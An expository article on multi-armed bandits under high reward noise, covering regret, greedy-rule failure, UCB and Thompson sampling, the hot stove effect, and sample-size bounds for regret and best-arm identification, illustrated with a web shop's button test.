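# Bandit Learning When Reward Noise Is Large Relative to the Gap Between Arms

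## Arms, gaps and noise

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one option from a fixed set and receives a random reward whose average depends on that option. The learner does not know these averages in advance and must estimate them from the rewards it collects, which come only from the options it picks. The difficulty depends largely on how widely the rewards from a single option vary compared with how far apart the options' averages are. When the variation is much larger, a worse option can look better for a long time, and a learner that trusts its early results may keep choosing it.

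William R. Thompson, a pathologist, posed the bandit problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, he was troubled by the cruelty of running a trial blindly while evidence built up for one drug over another. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice and then in people, who pulled the levers of a two-armed machine. "One-armed bandit" is an old term for a slot machine.

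### The model and its terms

Suppose a web shop wants to know whether its "buy it now" button sells more at the top of the page or at the bottom. The traditional approach is to split visitors into two groups of, say, 10,000, show each group one version and compare sales at the end. Unknown to the shop, 5.2% of visitors buy when the button is at the top and 5.0% when it is at the bottom.

Each position of the button is an *arm*, an option the learner can choose, with its own unknown reward distribution. The reward is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, and an arm's *mean* is its expected reward, here 0.052 or 0.050. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard model, in which the learner observes only the reward of the arm it chose, and each reward is drawn independently from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner's choices also don't affect what it can choose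 later, unlike in general reinforcement learning, where an action can change the situation the learner faces next.

The *gap*, written Δ, is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and another arm. Unless stated otherwise, the other arm is the second best. The shop's gap is 0.002. The *noise level*, σ, is the standard deviation of a single reward from an arm. For a reward that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, σ is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.22 for either button. The *noise-to-gap ratio*, σ/Δ, is about 110 for the shop, so a single visitor's response provides almost no information about which button is better.

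*Exploration* means choosing an arm to learn about it, and *exploitation* means choosing the arm that looks best on current evidence. The two conflict because the learner's choices determine which rewards it observes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats the bandit as the simplest problem in which gathering information and earning reward compete.

The usual measure of how well a learner handles this conflict is *regret*, the expected reward lost over a run by not always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the mean of the best arm and the learner chooses arm a(t) in round t, the regret over T rounds is

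R(T) = Tμ* − E[μ(a(1)) + … + μ(a(T))].

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that regret can never be negative under this definition, because it uses the means of the chosen arms rather than the rewards drawn from them. An equivalent formula, often easier to use, multiplies each arm's gap by the expected number of times the learner chooses that arm, then adds up the products. The shop's trial sends 10,000 visitors to the worse button and loses an average of 0.002 sales on each, so its regret is 20 sales. If the shop then picks the wrong button and keeps it for a million visitors, it loses another 2,000 sales.

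Some learners have a different task. In *best-arm identification* the learner has to name the best arm, and the rewards it collects on the way do not count. The task comes in two versions. With *fixed confidence*, the learner must reach a set error probability using as few samples as it can; with *fixed budget*, it has a set number of samples and tries to make the error probability small. A fixed-confidence method is *δ-correct* if it names a wrong arm with probability at most δ on every problem in the class considered. (This δ is an error probability and has nothing to do with the gap Δ.)

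A learner that is good at identifying the better arm does not necessarily keep regret low, and vice versa. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, studied two arms with Gaussian rewards, σ = 1 and an unknown gap. They proved that a learner that tests both arms and then commits permanently to one has a regret of at least about 4 ln(T)/Δ on long runs, if it is to perform acceptably whatever the gap. A learner that keeps mixing exploration with exploitation can achieve half that regret. A company that runs a clean test and then switches everyone to the winner therefore gives up some reward.

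### Why averages settle slowly

Most of the theory begins with Gaussian rewards, which follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Real rewards seldom do so exactly. Many results need only a weaker property, which is that extreme rewards are no more common than they would be under some Gaussian. Formally, a reward X with mean μ is *sub-Gaussian* with constant s if

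E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2) for every real number λ.

It follows that the chance of X exceeding its mean by ε or more is at most exp(−ε²/(2s²)). A Gaussian reward satisfies the condition with s = σ. Any reward between a and b satisfies it with s = (b − a)/2, so a sale-or-no-sale reward satisfies it with s = 1/2. Exponentially distributed rewards do not satisfy it for any s, because their large values are too frequent.

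The constant s is at least as large as the noise level and can be considerably larger. For a reward that is 1 on 5% of attempts and 0 otherwise, the noise level is 0.22, but the smallest s that satisfies the definition is about 0.39. Someone who knows only that the reward lies between 0 and 1 has to use s = 0.5.

The variances of independent rewards add, so the sum of n independent rewards from one arm has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard deviation of the average, called its *standard error*, is therefore σ/√n. With σ = 1, an average of 100 rewards typically lies about 0.1 from the true mean, and an average of 10,000 lies about 0.01 away. Each additional decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many samples.

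### The chance of ranking two arms wrongly

Take two arms with Gaussian rewards, the same noise level σ and means Δ apart, and sample each of them n times. The average of each arm is Gaussian with variance σ²/n. Subtract the better arm's average from the worse arm's. The difference is again Gaussian, its mean is −Δ, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, 2σ²/n. The worse arm comes out ahead when this difference is above zero, that is, when it lands more than Δ above its own mean. In units of its standard deviation, σ√(2/n), that distance is Δ√n/(σ√2). Hence

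P(the worse arm has the higher average) = Φ(−Δ√n/(σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The middle column below applies the formula to a gap Δ of 0.1 and a noise level σ of 1. The right-hand column shows the effect of halving the gap or doubling the noise, which is the same because the formula depends only on the ratio of Δ to σ.

| Samples from each arm | Δ = 0.1, σ = 1 | Δ = 0.05, σ = 1 (or Δ = 0.1, σ = 2) |
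|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 49% |
| 100 | 24% | 36% |
| 541 | 5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 2,164 | 0.05% | 5% |

One sample from each arm is barely better than tossing a coin. After 100 samples each, the wrong arm still leads in roughly one run out of four, and it takes 541 each, or 1,082 in all, to bring the figure down to one in twenty. Solving the formula for n gives the general rule:

n = 2z²(σ/Δ)²,

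where z is about 1.645 for an error of 5% and 2.326 for an error of 1%. The noise-to-gap ratio enters as a square, so halving the gap or doubling the noise multiplies the samples by four, from 541 to 2,164. Doing both multiplies them by sixteen. Whether a cleverer method could manage with far fewer is a question for the lower bounds on samples, but the square does not go away.

The shop can use the same formula as an approximation, because the average of several thousand yes-or-no rewards, including about 500 sales, is close to Gaussian. After 10,000 visitors per button, the worse button leads with probability of about 26%. Reducing that to 5% takes about 65,000 visitors per button. The approximation is poor when a sample contains only one or two successes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári caution against the common rule of thumb that 30 observations are enough.

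A looser guarantee holds without the Gaussian assumption. If both arms are sub-Gaussian with constant s, the probability that the worse arm leads after n samples each is at most exp(−nΔ²/(4s²)). With Δ = 0.1 and s = 1, this gives 8.2% at n = 1,000, where the exact Gaussian figure is 1.3%, and guaranteeing at most 5% takes 1,199 samples per arm. If the shop assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that s = 1/2, the bound requires about 750,000 visitors per button, compared with 65,000 in the Gaussian calculation. Most of the excess arises because the bound doesn't use the fact that sales are infrequent and the noise level is therefore low.

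Both calculations assume that n was fixed before anyone looked at the data. They can fail badly if the learner watches the averages to decide when to stop. In an extreme example from an exercise by Lattimore and Szepesvári, the learner keeps sampling until the average falls outside a confidence bound that should fail with only a small probability. This always happens eventually, so the bound fails every time. Bandit algorithms choose their samples based on earlier rewards, and their analysis has to allow for that dependence.

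### Three rules for choosing

Lattimore and Szepesvári open their book with an example in which a player has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid $10 twice and nothing otherwise, an average of $4. The right lever paid $10 once and nothing otherwise, an average of $2. Ten pulls remain. The evidence that the left lever is better is weak, because if both levers paid $10 with probability 0.3, their averages would still differ by $2 or more in about 73% of such experiments.

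The **greedy rule** tries each arm at least once, then always chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far. Here it keeps pulling the left lever for as long as that lever's average stays above $2. Meanwhile, the right lever's average cannot change, because nobody is pulling it. If its poor start was bad luck, the greedy rule cannot find out. This is the simplest route to a learning failure, a run in which the learner stops, or nearly stops, choosing the best arm and keeps choosing a worse one.

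The **UCB rule** (for *upper confidence bound*) chooses the arm with the highest sum of average reward and *exploration bonus*. The bonus allows for uncertainty, so it shrinks as the learner samples the arm and is proportional to the assumed noise level σ. In a common form it equals σ√(2 ln(1/α)/n), where n is the number of samples from that arm and α is a small probability, roughly the chance that the sum falls below the arm's true mean. In effect, the learner treats every arm as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. Both levers have been pulled five times and have the same bonus, so the player pulls the left one, which has the higher average. Because payments lie between $0 and $10, the player can use 5 for σ. Lattimore and Szepesvári's basic choice of α is one over the square of the total number of rounds, which is 1/400 here. If the left lever went on averaging about $4, the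 player would pull it about five more times and then return to the right one, whose bonus had not shrunk.

**Thompson sampling** chooses each arm with the probability that it is best according to current beliefs. The learner starts with a prior distribution over the arms' means and updates it after every reward. In each round, it draws one possible value for each mean from the updated distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Suppose the player starts out believing that every probability of a $10 payment is equally likely for each lever. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) used the same prior for Thompson sampling when comparing language models with standard bandit algorithms. After the ten pulls, the right lever is better with probability 3/11, so the player has about a 27% chance of pulling it next. That chance falls if the right lever keeps doing badly and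 rises if the left lever's early wins turn out to have been luck.

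## How noise makes a learner settle on the wrong arm

After a few noisy rewards, an arm's average can be well above or below its true mean. If a worse arm's average is too high, a greedy learner chooses that arm again, and the new rewards bring the average down until another arm's average is higher. If the best arm's average is too low, the learner stops choosing it, and the average stays too low because no new rewards correct it.

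### One greedy run

In one example, two arms give rewards of 1 or 0, with success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The gap is 0.1 and the noise level is about 0.5. The learner samples each arm ten times and then follows the greedy rule.

Suppose the worse arm has a lucky start and succeeds seven times out of ten, while the better arm succeeds five times out of ten. The learner picks the worse arm. If that arm then succeeds at its true rate, its record after 40 more pulls is 25 out of 50, level with the better arm, and one more failure makes the learner switch back. With a gap of 0.1 between the arms, the learner has lost about 40 × 0.1 = 4 expected rewards.

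Suppose instead that the better arm starts badly, with three successes out of ten, and the worse arm has five. The learner again picks the worse arm. After 100 more pulls and 45 more successes, that arm's average is 50/110, or 0.455, which is almost exactly its true mean. The better arm's average is still 0.3. The new data don't reveal the error, because the only wrong estimate is for the arm the learner isn't pulling.

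The learner returns to the better arm only if the worse arm's average falls below 0.3. Immediately after the initial samples, the quickest way for this to happen is seven failures in a row, which has a probability of 1.5%. A hundred pulls later, it would take about 57 failures in a row. Including slower declines, the probability of ever returning is below 7%. (The worse arm's successes, minus 0.3 for each pull, form a random walk that starts at 2 and gains 0.15 per pull on average. Lundberg's inequality bounds the probability that it ever falls to zero by e^(−2.7).) A learner that never returns loses an expected 100 rewards in every further 1,000 rounds. About one run in twenty starts at least as badly as this one.

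### How often it happens

For Gaussian rewards, the chance of getting stuck follows from the earlier formula for ranking two arms wrongly. After N₀ samples of each arm, the probability that the greedy rule never samples the better arm again is at least the square of the probability that the worse arm leads:

P(never again) ≥ Φ(−Δ√N₀/(σ√2))².

Let X and Z be independent standard normal variables. The better arm's average stays at μ₁ + σX/√N₀, where μ₁ is its mean. The worse arm's average keeps moving, but its lowest point ever is no lower than a variable with the distribution of μ₂ − σ|Z|/√N₀, because a running average, read backwards from the distant future, behaves like a Brownian motion that starts at the true mean. The learner is stuck if −X exceeds Δ√N₀/σ + |Z|. That inequality holds exactly when both (−X − Z)/√2 and (−X + Z)/√2 exceed Δ√N₀/(σ√2). These are also independent standard normals,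 so the probability that both exceed this threshold is the product of the probabilities that each does.

With Δ = 0.1, σ = 1 and 100 samples of each arm, the bound is about 6%, and it rises towards 25% as the noise grows relative to the gap. If, after its trial, the web shop always shows the button with the higher sales rate so far, it has about a 7% chance of never showing the better one again. This is a minimum for the rate of learning failure, because in some runs the shop returns to the better button and later abandons it again. Committing permanently to the winner of the trial would be worse, with a 26% chance of keeping the wrong button.

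Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, proved the first general result of this kind for rewards of 0 or 1. Their setting is a review platform where each customer reads all earlier reviews and picks the product that looks best. Customers acting in their own interest therefore collectively follow a greedy rule, even though nobody imposes it. Researchers already knew that greedy learning fails if every initial sample of the better arm is a 0 and the other arm has at least one success. But if the better arm has a success probability of 0.55 and 100 initial samples, the chance that all of them are 0 is around 10⁻³⁵, so this case hardly matters in practice.

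Banihashem and colleagues replaced this with a far larger bound. If the gap is below about 1/√N₀, the probability that the greedy rule never again picks the better arm is at least of order 1/√N₀. For larger gaps, the bound also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially in N₀Δ². The result requires both means to stay some distance from 0 and 1. The greedy rule's regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the regret of good bandit algorithms grows only logarithmically.

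The proof combines two independent events: the better arm's average falls below a threshold slightly under the worse arm's mean, and the worse arm's average never drops below a slightly higher threshold. This gives a lower bound on the failure probability, with an unspecified constant, and the true probability can be much higher. In the Gaussian calculation, a gap equal to σ/√N₀ gives a failure probability of at least 6% however large N₀ is.

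Another simulation used two arms with success probabilities of either 0.55 and 0.45 or 0.51 and 0.49. It ran 1,000 times for 1,000 rounds and recorded, for each round, the fraction of runs that chose the worse arm from then until the end. A substantial fraction of runs settled on the worse arm at both gaps. The failures at the wider gap are more informative, because identifying the better arm with a 5% error there takes about 135 samples per arm, so 1,000 rounds are ample for a learner that explores. At the narrower gap it takes about 3,400 per arm, so no rule could reliably find the better arm in 1,000 rounds.

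A learner can settle on the wrong arm even when its prior beliefs are accurate. Suppose the means of two arms are drawn from the learner's prior distribution, and the learner always picks the arm with the higher expected mean given the data so far. Banihashem and colleagues showed that if the prior favours arm 1 by 0.1 on average, there is at least a 10% probability that the learner never tries arm 2. The learner's estimate of arm 1's advantage starts at 0.1 and has no tendency to drift up or down, so its average over all runs stays at 0.1. In runs where the learner tries arm 2, the estimate has fallen to zero or below by the first try. The other runs must bring the average up to 0.1, and since the advantage cannot exceed 1, this requires at least 10% of all runs. Arm 2 is the better arm in some of these runs, provided the prior leaves enough room for it to be excellent.

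### Why a fixed margin of uncertainty is not enough

A natural remedy is to allow for uncertainty when comparing the arms. Banihashem and colleagues studied learners that give each arm a score in the interval average ± √(η/n), where n is the number of samples from that arm, and then choose the arm with the highest score. For rewards between 0 and 1, the interval contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2η), so 95% intervals correspond to an η of about 1.8. The greedy rule has η = 0. The class also includes rules that pick the score at random within the interval, or that favour one arm over the other.

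All of these learners fail with probability at least e^(−O(η)) if η stays constant as the run gets longer. (The constant in the O depends on how close the means may come to 0 or 1. With many initial samples, the bound also includes a factor of order √((1 + η)/N₀), as in the greedy case.) A wider interval makes failure less likely but not impossible. Once the learner stops pulling an arm, that arm's bonus stays at √(η/n), so a sufficiently bad start leaves its score permanently below the other arm's. A bonus scaled to an underestimate of the noise has the same weakness.

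The UCB rule avoids this by making η grow with the length of the run. With the choice of α given earlier and rewards between 0 and 1, η equals the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 6.9 for 1,000 rounds. The estimated failure probability then shrinks fast enough with longer runs to keep regret logarithmic.

For learners that always use the top of the interval, Banihashem and colleagues proved a matching upper bound on regret, of the order of

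T·Δ·e^(−Ω(η))·(1 + ln(1/Δ)) + η/Δ.

Here the Ω hides another constant. The first term is the regret from runs that fail, and the second is the regret from exploring in runs that succeed. Together with the lower bound, this shows that the probability of failure falls exponentially with η and no faster. In the paper's simulations, larger values of η also produced fewer failures, and extending the runs to 10,000 rounds made this easier to see.

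Pessimism, which means scoring each arm by the bottom of its interval, does not help. The penalty shrinks only for the arm the learner keeps sampling, so the neglected arm looks even worse by comparison. For small gaps and enough initial samples, any mixture of pessimistic learners fails with probability at least of order 1/√N₀, the same bound as for the greedy rule. A few optimistic learners among many can make up for this. If each learner is optimistic with probability q and all see the same data, the exploration term in the regret bound becomes η/(qΔ) and the failure term keeps its form. An operator could therefore send a small, constant share of decisions through a UCB rule and leave the rest unchanged, but learning would be slower.

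*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether some exploration by each user is enough to keep the group from settling on the wrong arm. Each user makes m consecutive choices, called an episode, as when somebody tries several prompts on an AI system and shares the results. Users have a reason to explore because they can use an early discovery later in the same episode. The model has two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, an option to skip a round, and a small penalty for each pull. A user may care about the sum of the rewards, the best one or the worst one.

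Learning can still fail for any fixed episode length m. A user tries a doubtful arm only if a few successes could make it worth choosing before the episode ends. Once the arm's record is so poor that even m − 1 successes in a row would not raise its expected mean above the other arm's, no later user tries it. The proved lower bound on the failure probability falls exponentially with m, but how the actual probability changes with m is an open question. The result also depends on the cost and the option to skip. Without them, users who care only about their best reward are indifferent after a success, and if they break ties at random, they explore without intending to and learning succeeds.

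### When the greedy rule does well

Exploration can leave the present user worse off for the benefit of later users. In a drug trial, it can mean giving a patient a treatment that the evidence so far suggests is inferior, so it is useful to know when a learner can do without exploration. In the cases where theory supports the greedy rule, either the learner finds out about an arm without choosing it, or neglecting one good arm does little harm because many others are nearly as good.

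**Informative structure.** In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) studied problems in which the learner knows a finite set of possible reward functions that each give the mean of every arm. Their greedy learner finds the function that best fits the data by least squares and picks that function's best arm. Their condition for success is *self-identifiability*, which means that knowing the exact mean of any suboptimal arm is enough to conclude that it is suboptimal.

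Suppose, for instance, that a learner knows that two arms' success probabilities add up to 1. If it samples the worse arm long enough to learn that its probability is 0.45, it can infer that the other's is 0.55. Without knowing the sum, it can't infer anything about the other arm, whose probability might be 0.35. Slivkins and colleagues call a reward function with the other arm at 0.35 a *decoy*. It gives the correct probability for the arm that the learner keeps choosing, but wrongly makes that arm the best.

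A learner can rule out an arm without knowing every arm's mean. In an example from Slivkins and colleagues, the possible means of three arms are (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (7, 6, 5), and the true means are (2, 1, 3). Once the learner knows that the first arm's mean is 2, only the first two possibilities remain, and the first arm is not the best in either.

For Gaussian rewards with σ = 1, Slivkins and colleagues proved that the greedy rule has logarithmic regret on self-identifiable problems, whatever the initial data. On other problems, starting with one sample per arm leaves the rule stuck on a decoy forever with positive probability, though that probability may be very small. The regret bound grows with (K/Γ)², where K is the number of arms and Γ is the smallest non-zero difference between an arm's true mean and its mean under another candidate function. Noise therefore still matters, since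 closely spaced candidates take longer to tell apart.

These successes have little to do with the greedy rule itself. Under self-identifiability, any algorithm succeeds as long as it stops choosing an arm once it has confidently established the arm's mean and that the arm is suboptimal. Self-identifiability is also a demanding condition, since decoys exist for almost all problems in several standard classes, including those where the mean reward is a linear function of the arm's features and those where similar arms have similar means.

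**Varied contexts.** In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a description of the current user. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) assumed that each arm's expected reward is a linear function of d features. An adversary sets the features in every round, and then random Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ shifts them slightly. This noise is separate from the reward noise σ.

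If all arms share the same coefficients, the greedy rule needs no initial data, and its regret is at most of order √(Td)/ρ², up to logarithmic factors. Each reward helps the learner estimate the common coefficients, and so the expected rewards of arms it did not choose. The random shifts ensure that the learner sees variation in every feature over time.

If each arm has its own coefficients, a neglected arm can recover only when a context arrives in which it looks best. The learner then needs enough initial samples of each arm to keep its estimates roughly right. The number required does not depend on the length of the run, but Kannan and colleagues found simple examples where, with too few samples, regret grows linearly with constant probability. Slivkins and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion using their own condition. They found that linear problems with sufficiently diverse contexts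 are self-identifiable, while those whose contexts vary in too few directions can contain decoys.

Adding arms does not by itself make a learner less likely to settle on the wrong one. With one good arm and several equally bad ones, the lower bound of Banihashem and colleagues on the failure probability rises in proportion to the number of bad arms, up to one half, because the learner can get stuck on any of them. Adding arms can help when many of them are nearly as good as the best. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) considers at least √T arms with means drawn at random between 0 and 1, where the chance that a mean is within ε of 1 is proportional to ε.

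With 0/1 rewards and about √T arms, the greedy rule's regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than order √T. If there are more arms, the learner should first pick about √T of them at random and ignore the rest. The proved guarantee for Gaussian rewards is weaker, but regret still grows more slowly than T. In 400 simulated runs with σ = 1, the greedy rule outperformed a UCB rule restricted to a random subset of √T arms, and a greedy rule on a random subset did best. The UCB rules lost reward because they kept testing arms that were clearly poor.

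The same kind of event that traps a learner in the two-arm case helps it here. An arm's average may never fall below a given level, and when there are many good arms, this is likely to happen for at least one of them. For 0/1 rewards, Bayati and colleagues showed that an arm with a mean of at least 0.95 has at least a 20% chance of keeping its average above 0.9 for ever. If 1,000 arms have means spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that no arm does so is less than 1 in 20,000. When one does, the learner eventually abandons any arm whose average settles below 0.9. It will probably not find the very best arm, since the top two means typically differ by only about 0.001. The greedy rule therefore suits earning reward here, but not best-arm identification.

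Two buttons on a web page meet none of these conditions. One button's sales give no information about the other's, the shop cannot tell visitors apart, and there are not many nearly equal alternatives. The shop therefore has to give up some sales to explore.

### The hot stove effect

People show the same asymmetry. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They proposed that it explains behaviour that looks like a dislike of risk or change. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell showed formally that sampling a seemingly inferior option less often, without avoiding it completely, is enough to make beliefs about it too negative.

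When arms differ in noise, a learner is most likely to wrongly avoid the noisier one. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (Toyokawa and Gaissmaier, 2022) compares a safe option that always pays 1 with a risky option that pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, so only the risky option can pay less than expected. In the paper's standard model of trial-and-error learning, a learning rate a sets how strongly the latest reward changes the estimate, and a parameter b sets how strictly the learner follows its estimates. In the long run, the learner comes to prefer the safe option whenever a(b + 1) exceeds 2, although the risky one pays 50% more on average. The paper's model fitted to data from 585 people predicted that, in tasks where the risky option paid more on average, participants would choose it more often if they could see what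 others in their group chose. Moderate copying leads some people to retry an option they had given up on.

Missing information only partly explains why people adapt less well when an option improves over time than when it gets worse. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared people who saw the rewards of both options with people who saw only the reward of the one they chose. Those who saw both rewards picked the better option 52% of the time in the improving case and 64% in the worsening one. The difference was larger for those who saw only one reward, at 44% and 67%.

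*Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 382 people in total, in which participants had to sample every option regularly, including those they would not have chosen. Unusually good or bad odds at the start had no detectable effect on their choices by the end.

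## Working out how many samples are needed

How much the shop should explore depends on its goal. If it wants to sell as much as possible over the whole run, it should stop testing once testing another visitor would lose more sales than the extra information is likely to save. If it wants to find the best button position, perhaps because a redesign will fix that position for years, it needs enough data to make a wrong choice unlikely. The two goals lead to different formulas, although (σ/Δ)² appears in both. The formulas below treat σ as known and equal for all arms.

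### Samples for low regret

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no learner can have low regret on every problem without sampling each worse arm a minimum number of times. For Gaussian rewards, each worse arm adds at least about

2σ² ln(T)/Δ

to the regret on long runs, where Δ is that arm's own gap. The theorem covers learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem. This condition excludes a learner that always picks arm 1 and does well whenever arm 1 happens to be the best.

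The proof compares the real problem with one where the worse arm is the best. The *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* measures how easily samples tell two distributions apart. It is the average amount that one sample adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of the true distribution. For two Gaussians with the same σ and means Δ apart, it is Δ²/(2σ²). If the worse arm's mean were slightly more than Δ higher, it would be the best arm, and neglecting it would cause regret proportional to T. The learner must therefore keep the probability of wrongly neglecting it to about 1/T. This requires a log-likelihood ratio of about ln(T), which takes about 2σ² ln(T)/Δ² samples of the worse arm, and each sample adds Δ to the regret.

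The regret bound grows as the gap shrinks, but regret can't exceed ΔT, the loss from always choosing the worse arm. With K arms, the two limits meet where Δ is about σ√(K/T), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a run of T rounds, worst-case regret is largest at this gap, where it is of order σ√(KT). With two arms, σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this gap is about 0.014. At smaller gaps, the learner will often miss the better arm, but this adds little regret.

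The trade-off is easiest to see in a learner that samples each of two arms n times and then commits to the one with the higher average. Its regret is

R = Δ[n + (T − 2n)Φ(−Δ√n/(σ√2))].

The first term is the cost of testing the worse arm, and the second is the cost of committing to it by mistake. For Δ = 0.1, σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the formula gives:

| Samples from each arm | Chance of committing to the worse arm | Regret from testing | Regret after committing | Total regret |
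|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24% | 10 | 235 | 245 |
| 541 | 5% | 54 | 45 | 99 |
| 677 | 3.3% | 68 | 28 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 100 | 10 | 110 |

The value 677 comes from a formula by Garivier and colleagues that nearly minimises regret. Testing too little increases regret much more than testing too much. A trial of 1,000 samples per arm raises regret about 15% above the minimum, while a trial of 100 more than doubles it. If the shop expects a million visitors in total, its plan to test 10,000 per button has an expected loss of about 530 sales. Testing 75,000 per button would reduce that to about 217.

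This calculation requires the gap, which the learner usually doesn't know. If the gap were 0.5 instead of 0.1, 677 samples per arm would produce a regret of 338, while 71 per arm would produce 43. Garivier and colleagues worked out how much knowing the gap reduces regret on long runs, as well as the factor of two between committing and continuing to explore. The table gives the lowest possible regret as a multiple of σ² ln(T)/Δ.

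| Strategy | Gap unknown | Gap known |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size trial, then commit | no trial size works for all gaps | 4 |
| Trial that stops when the evidence is strong enough, then commit | 4 | 1 |
| Mixing exploration and exploitation throughout | 2 | 1/2 |

Knowing the gap helps because it leaves fewer possibilities to rule out. A learner that doesn't know the gap has to rule out the case where the worse arm is actually slightly better, which would put that arm's mean just over 0.1 above its true value if the gap is 0.1. A learner that knows the gap is exactly 0.1 only has to rule out the case where the worse arm is better by 0.1, which would put its mean 0.2 above its true value. Doubling the difference in means quadruples the KL divergence, so the learner that knows the gap needs about a quarter of the samples.

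These constants describe very long runs and predict regret poorly in ordinary ones. For the example above, the long-run formula for a fixed-size trial, 4σ² ln(T)/Δ, gives 368, almost four times the regret of the 677-sample trial. A finite-run bound by Garivier and colleagues, in which TΔ²/σ² largely replaces T inside the logarithm, gives 108. Whether a run is long depends on the number of rounds relative to (σ/Δ)², and 10,000 rounds is only 100 times that here.

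The same pattern appears in real data. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, ran standard algorithms on ratings of ten popular films, counting a rating of at least 4 out of 5 as a reward. After 20,000 rounds, the algorithms that match the Lai–Robbins bound on long runs had 53% to 81% of the regret it predicts. UCB1, a simple form of the UCB rule, had four times the predicted regret. The bound is useful for comparing problems and spotting wasteful algorithms, but a learner can have less regret than the bound over a run of practical length.

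### Samples for naming the better of two arms

For best-arm identification, a similar comparison gives a bound that holds at any length. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved the inequality behind it. Let arm 1 be the better arm, and consider an alternative problem where arm 2 is better. If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of samples the learner takes from each arm before it stops, every δ-correct learner satisfies

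E[N₁]·KL₁ + E[N₂]·KL₂ ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ).

KL₁ and KL₂ are the KL divergences between each arm's real distribution and its distribution in the alternative problem, so the left side is the average evidence the learner collects against the alternative. The learner's choices of arm add nothing to this evidence because it follows the same rule in both problems. On the right, kl(x, y) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y. A δ-correct learner names arm 1 with probability at least 1 − δ in the real problem and at most δ in the alternative, so its answer alone provides at least kl(1 − δ, δ) of evidence on average. The full record of samples provides at least as much evidence as the answer.

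The alternative that gives the strongest bound is the one hardest to distinguish from the real problem. Take both means to the midpoint between them, then reverse their order by a tiny amount. Each arm has moved by Δ/2, so each KL divergence is (Δ/2)²/(2σ²) = Δ²/(8σ²). The left side becomes the expected total number of samples multiplied by Δ²/(8σ²). Since kl(1 − δ, δ) is at least ln(1/(2.4δ)),

expected total samples ≥ (8σ²/Δ²)·ln(1/(2.4δ)).

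For Δ = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,700. Keeping the exact value of kl(0.95, 0.05), which is 2.65, raises the bound to 2,120. Moving just one arm past the other would have given a bound half as large. (If the arms have different noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, 8σ² becomes 2(σ₁ + σ₂)² and the noisier arm needs more samples.)

The earlier fixed-size test used 541 samples per arm, or 1,082 in total, and also had an error of 5%. That total is half the bound, which is possible because the test is not δ-correct. Its designer chose 541 for a gap of 0.1, and at a gap of 0.05 the test picks the wrong arm 21% of the time. A δ-correct learner must keep its error below 5% at every gap, including gaps so small that it will need millions of samples. It therefore can't stop until it has ruled out even a tiny gap in the other direction.

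If the gap is known, a test that can stop early needs even fewer samples on average. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* from the 1940s tracks how much more likely the data are if arm 1 leads by Δ than if arm 2 does, and stops when that ratio is high or low enough. For a gap of 0.1 and a 5% error, it needs about 530 samples on average. As the permitted error shrinks, its average sample size approaches a quarter of a fixed-size test's. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that this advantage disappears when the means of the Gaussian arms are unknown. The best δ-correct learner then needs about (8σ²/Δ²)·ln(1/δ) samples when δ is small, as does a fixed-size test designed for the true gap. At an error of one in a million, the fixed-size test takes about 9,000 samples, and the lower bound for a δ-correct learner is about 11,000.

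### Deciding when to stop

If the gap is unknown and an experimenter stops an ordinary test as soon as the result looks significant, the error rate rises, because every look at the data gives noise another chance to cross the threshold. Suppose two buttons sell equally well and a shop declares a winner whenever the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of tests with a single look. With five equally spaced looks, the shop declares a winner in 14% of trials, and with 100 looks in 37%. If one button is very slightly better, almost half of the declared winners are the worse button.

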